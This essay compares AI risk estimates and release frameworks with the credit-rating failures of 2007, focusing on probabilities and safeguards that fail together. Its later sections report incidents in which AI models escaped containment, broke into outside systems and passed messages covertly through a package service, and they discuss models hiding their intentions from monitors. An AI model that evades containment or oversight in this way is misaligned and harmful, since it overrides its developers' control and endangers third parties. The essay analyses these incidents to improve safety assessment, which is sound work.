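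These experiments only partly apply to AI risk. The participants estimated quantities that can be looked up in an almanac, not probabilities of unique events. Splitting helped most with extreme numbers, and a risk of 5 percent isn't one. The parts should also be easier to judge than the whole, which seems true of whether companies will want to build powerful AI, but much less true of whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of human control.

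Some informal evidence supports multiplying probabilities. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's argument, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. That is one person's memory, and good forecasters may have succeeded for other reasons, but it counts against the advice never to use the method.

### The complaint that no estimate is reliable

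The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have no good way to arrive at such numbers. Insurers can estimate risk from past car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to be used this way. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with physics, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

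In a months-long tournament in 2022, participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent. The estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a forecasting expert at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100.

A forecaster's good record on other questions isn't enough to show whether to believe their estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on the subject.

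Soares thinks estimates like Carlsmith's are too low, while Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI risk estimates in general are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to direct guesses as much as to multiplied probabilities, and the forecasters in the tournament mostly didn't use quantitative models. Listing premises helps explain a forecaster's numbers, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, but it can't supply the missing evidence. Multiplying six guesses can also make the answer look more scientific than one guess would. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, responds to the lack of evidence by recommending ways to describe uncertainty without relying on probabilities.

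Agreement among forecasters doesn't supply that evidence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to a question that researchers had already put to human experts. The median was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the experts gave. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors. Treating them as 241 independent opinions would repeat the mistake of treating 150 mortgage securities as unrelated companies.

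### Estimates that model dependence

Some recent work on AI risk models dependence directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which events affect the probability of which others. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how AI would change the chance of success at each step. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage.

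The experts had to estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step had succeeded and that the attacker's AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The second assumption works like the common factor $Z$. If a capable AI helps with every step, holding its ability fixed removes that source of correlation, as holding the state of the world fixed did in the earlier example.

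Conditioning only on the previous step is safe if an attack stops at the first failure, because reaching step five means steps one to four succeeded. But an expert who thinks about the previous step in isolation will leave out some of the dependence, like the forecaster who got 14 percent instead of 26.6. Besides AI ability, the steps also share a target, and a badly defended one is easier to attack at every stage. Where an attacker could succeed by any of several techniques, the formula treats the techniques as independent, which overstates the chance of success if they tend to fail together.

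Murray and colleagues also avoided a subtler mistake by calculating each expert's full result before pooling, instead of averaging the experts' answers at each step. If one expert believes in the dangerous world from the earlier example and another in the safe one, averaging their answers for each premise gives 4.7 percent, while averaging their final results gives 26.6 percent. Even so, the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

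*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the use of Bayesian networks for AI risk as underexplored, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that simpler models often treat their variables as independent or weakly correlated. In a Bayesian network, an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can require 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also identifies a lack of methods for failures that strike several AI systems together.

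*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence. The paper recommends copulas, among other tools, and suggests that they could describe related failures across many AI agents, but it acknowledges that choosing the right copula can be hard. The rating agencies lacked the data to estimate even one ρ well, and there are no past AI catastrophes to provide data.

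## What changes when AI risk estimates are used to approve systems

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate was part of an argument, and no company needed it to release a product. An AAA rating, by contrast, let pension funds buy a security and let banks hold it with a fifth of the usual capital. On trading desks, the Gaussian copula helped justify recording Day 1 profit. AI risk estimates have begun to play a similar role in regulation and in companies' release decisions, though approval so far depends less strictly on them.

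### Estimates in law and in release decisions

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Following it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, as the chapter's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer identifies the large-scale risks of a model, works out how each could lead to harm, and tests the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer uses the results in estimating how probable and severe each risk is. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on what companies did before.

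OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company uses risk estimates to decide whether to deploy a model. It covers both the EU's code and a Californian law. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. These harms include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI may deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

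So approval does depend on an estimate here, but there is no equivalent of Fitch's 0.19 percent for AAA. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Staff then make a "holistic judgment" about the evidence. There is no single parameter that someone could adjust to get the grade they want, but outsiders also have nothing to recalculate. Murray and colleagues object to this kind of system because it measures capabilities and not risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

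OpenAI has since added more stages of review. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research in a sealed environment, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

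The company also wants a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is low enough, before it continues any large training run of a certain kind. For now this is mostly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

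These reviews sometimes go against OpenAI's commercial interest. In September 2026, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. More often, an unfavourable result leads to conditions on release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave an earlier model its highest rating for cyber capability, which meant stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

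Refusals are easier to spot than lenient approvals. Griffin and Tang could show that S&P's ratings were generous only because they could compare them with the results of S&P's own model. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI release if the company's judgement is the only result.

Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. In April 2026, it described the overall risk from its model Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

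Four months is quick compared with the five years S&P kept its ρ of 0.3 while the pools filled with subprime mortgages. However, Anthropic's April report had already disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and had judged them not to be a significant danger at that level of capability. The new rating didn't stop the release of Fable 5.1, so "very low" was evidently not a condition of approval. A word is also harder to test than a letter grade. Once 56 percent of BBB securities had defaulted, the estimate of 0.488 percent was clearly wrong, but it's unclear how many incidents would show that "low" was wrong unless somebody attaches a frequency to it.

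Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also splits the risk into parts, with eight named pathways to harm, such as sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions in governments, plus a category for the rest. Any one pathway would be enough for harm, so dependence between them matters less than an error shared by all the estimates. If each named pathway has a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one can't exceed 0.8 percent, however closely they are linked. But splitting the risk into eight doesn't protect against a misjudgement of the model's motives, which could make all eight estimates wrong together. If each should have been 1 percent, the ceiling is 8 percent.

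### How one quantitative model gets its numbers

Murray and colleagues took a more numerical approach in their cyberattack models. They combined types of attacker, target and method, dropped the unrealistic and repetitive combinations, and chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

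They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. One expert checked each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked security experts to assume levels of AI ability defined by two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. The experts gave their estimates as ranges, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. A computer drew random values from these ranges and combined them into a distribution of total damage.

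The weakest part of the estimate is the inference from test problems to attacks. Neither set of problems tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although some of the attacks depend on it. Murray and colleagues had to assume that skill at the coding tasks is some guide to skill at social engineering, and they list this as a limitation. S&P made a similar assumption when it borrowed a correlation from company debt.

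Murray and colleagues asked experts for one probability covering every use of the same tactic in an attack, so the experts could allow for dependence between those uses without having to describe it. For example, an attacker may need to move from one computer to another three times, and a trick that works once will probably work again. Suppose each move has a 50 percent chance of success. If the moves are independent, the chance of completing all three is 12.5 percent. If success at the first guarantees success at the others, it is 50 percent. Murray and colleagues decided against mapping each attack in full, partly because that would have required too many estimates of how one step depends on another.

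The four main factors can also be correlated. In a simple example, AI has an equal chance of doubling each factor or leaving it unchanged. If the factors are independent, expected damage rises to about 5.1 times its original level. If either all four double or none does, it rises to 8.5 times, and the chance of a 16-fold increase goes from one in 16 to one in two, even though the probabilities for each factor are the same in both cases. Murray and colleagues pooled only the experts' final results, which preserves some of this correlation because an expert who is pessimistic about every factor will also give a pessimistic final result.

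Murray and colleagues also compared the experts with the language model that replaced them in the other scenarios. The model's probabilities were close to the experts', but its estimates of total risk were lower and expressed less uncertainty. The gap in total risk widened as the tasks got harder. A human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values, but such a check would catch an extreme error more easily than a slight tendency to underestimate. That tendency would matter a great deal if a company used this cheaper method to decide whether to release an AI model.

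### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI's safety reviews depend on combining probabilities, even when nobody writes them down. The company relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others are supposed to prevent or limit the harm. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would be very safe together if they failed independently, but less safe if they tended to fail for the same reasons.

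Suppose each layer fails 5 percent of the time against nine models in ten, but 55 percent of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good at getting round controls. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time on average.

| How the four layers fail | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| More often against one model in ten | about 1 in 110 |
| All or none | 1 in 10 |

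An unusually capable model plays the same role here as the recession did in the 100-loan pool. Testing one layer at a time would give 10 percent in every row, so it would not show how the rows differ.

An incident in July 2026 shows that the concern is practical. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for fetching software packages. They also reached the internet through that service, so the two barriers shared a weak point. In September, another model reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS server, part of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then added blocks at two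 independent layers.

A model's capability could be a broader common factor. In OpenAI's framework, a model is in the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test and hide its intentions from monitors. Such a model would make both the release tests and the later monitoring less trustworthy. Also, fewer than four layers are sometimes in use. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm.

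### AI estimates beside credit ratings

OpenAI and Murray et al. look to nuclear power and aviation for standards. The comparison with credit ratings and the recommendations based on it are inferences from the facts on each side.

| | Ratings of ABS CDOs | AI risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the key numbers | Judgement, and values borrowed from company debt | Judgement, and tests of related skills |
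| Record of failures | Few defaults and no recent national slump | Small incidents and no catastrophe |
| Who gains from a good result | The arranger, and the agency through fees | The developer, which often makes the estimate |
| How the work is divided | One group for mortgages, another for CDOs | Separate tests for each danger and safeguard |
| Market price as a check | None until 2007 | None |
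| Effect of a good result | Written into rules for banks and investors | Mostly up to the developer |

Trading desks that used the copula had market prices, but rating agencies that used it did not. AI risk estimates also lack a market price, so in this respect they resemble the agencies' ratings, which did far more damage than the desks' use of the copula.

The incentives are harder to compare. No trader's bonus depends on an AI risk estimate, and no developer can book ten years of profit because the estimated risk is low. But a developer can't earn money from a model it doesn't release, and it usually assesses its own models, whereas an arranger at least had to persuade another company. Being exposed to a loss also doesn't make people cautious if they believe an estimate that rules it out. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept their super-senior tranches even though losses would hurt them, so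 the harm a disaster would do to developers may not make them careful either.

AI developers have two advantages over the rating agencies. They have had failures to learn from while the damage was still small, whereas the agencies had almost none, and they have made changes in response. The July incident led OpenAI to rebuild its research systems, and similar incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. But a record of small escapes can't show how often a large one will happen, just as ordinary share price movements couldn't show how many companies would fail together in a panic.

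The other difference is that many AI risk estimates, including Carlsmith's, are not used to approve anything. An overconfident estimate can still mislead readers, but critics can dispute it in public, and nobody loses a sale by agreeing with them. Errors become harder to correct as regulators and companies start to use the same methods to approve systems.

### What the credit case recommends

In an unpublished check, one rating agency went back to the mortgages and got a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.3. This is the best argument for analysing a risk down to its underlying causes. For an AI system, that means tracing every safeguard back to the software, passwords, staff and AI models it relies on, and looking for anything that appears twice. This would have shown that two barriers relied on the package service. Like the analysis of mortgages, such tracing takes a lot of work, and the list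 will never be complete. It is therefore useful to also attack the whole system at once, as OpenAI does by setting teams of its strongest models to break out of its containment.

Publishing how a risk estimate changes with the assumed dependence is much easier than proving which assumption is right. Nobody in 2005 could have proved that ρ should be 0.5, but the sales documents could have stated that a ρ of 0.5 would reduce the senior tranche from AAA to A. Investors would then have known what they were relying on. A safety case could give its result for independent safeguards, for closely linked ones, and for a guess in between. If the model is acceptable only when the safeguards are independent, the approval depends on that assumption, and somebody should have to defend it. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid,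 and these results would be a natural addition to that record.

The evidence for using a second method is less encouraging. S&P and Moody's used different models but almost always agreed on AAA, partly because each adjusted its results towards the other's when the other's were more generous. A second estimate is useful only if the people making it commit to an answer before they see the first, and if both are published. Murray and colleagues published the gap between their human and simulated experts' estimates. Readers who saw only the simulated experts' estimates would not have known that they might be low.

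The most obvious remedy, and the hardest to arrange, is an assessor who doesn't gain from the answer. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's code requires independent outside evaluators unless the developer can't find a qualified one or its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. The second exemption saves work in the way that letter grades did. If ten later models are approved by comparison with the first, all eleven approvals depend on one evaluation, and any flaw it missed may be in all of them.

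OpenAI wrote in its framework only that it "may" seek outside opinions. In November 2026 the company went further. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, a way to settle disputes, and rules for publication. These are good precautions, but rating agencies were outside companies too, and arrangers could still take their business elsewhere. An AI developer that can choose and replace its assessors has the same power over them, whether or not it uses it. A regulator could instead appoint the assessors or set standards that all of them must meet. OpenAI supports two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, which would be a step toward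 such standards.

The leverage ratio gives banks some protection even when their risk estimates are wrong. The closest equivalent for AI is the ability to stop a model quickly, whatever the result of its safety review. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, its monitoring detected the model's contact with the outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since made the shutdown automatic when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. This removes the delay for failures the monitors can recognise, but a person must still order the shutdown for any other failure.
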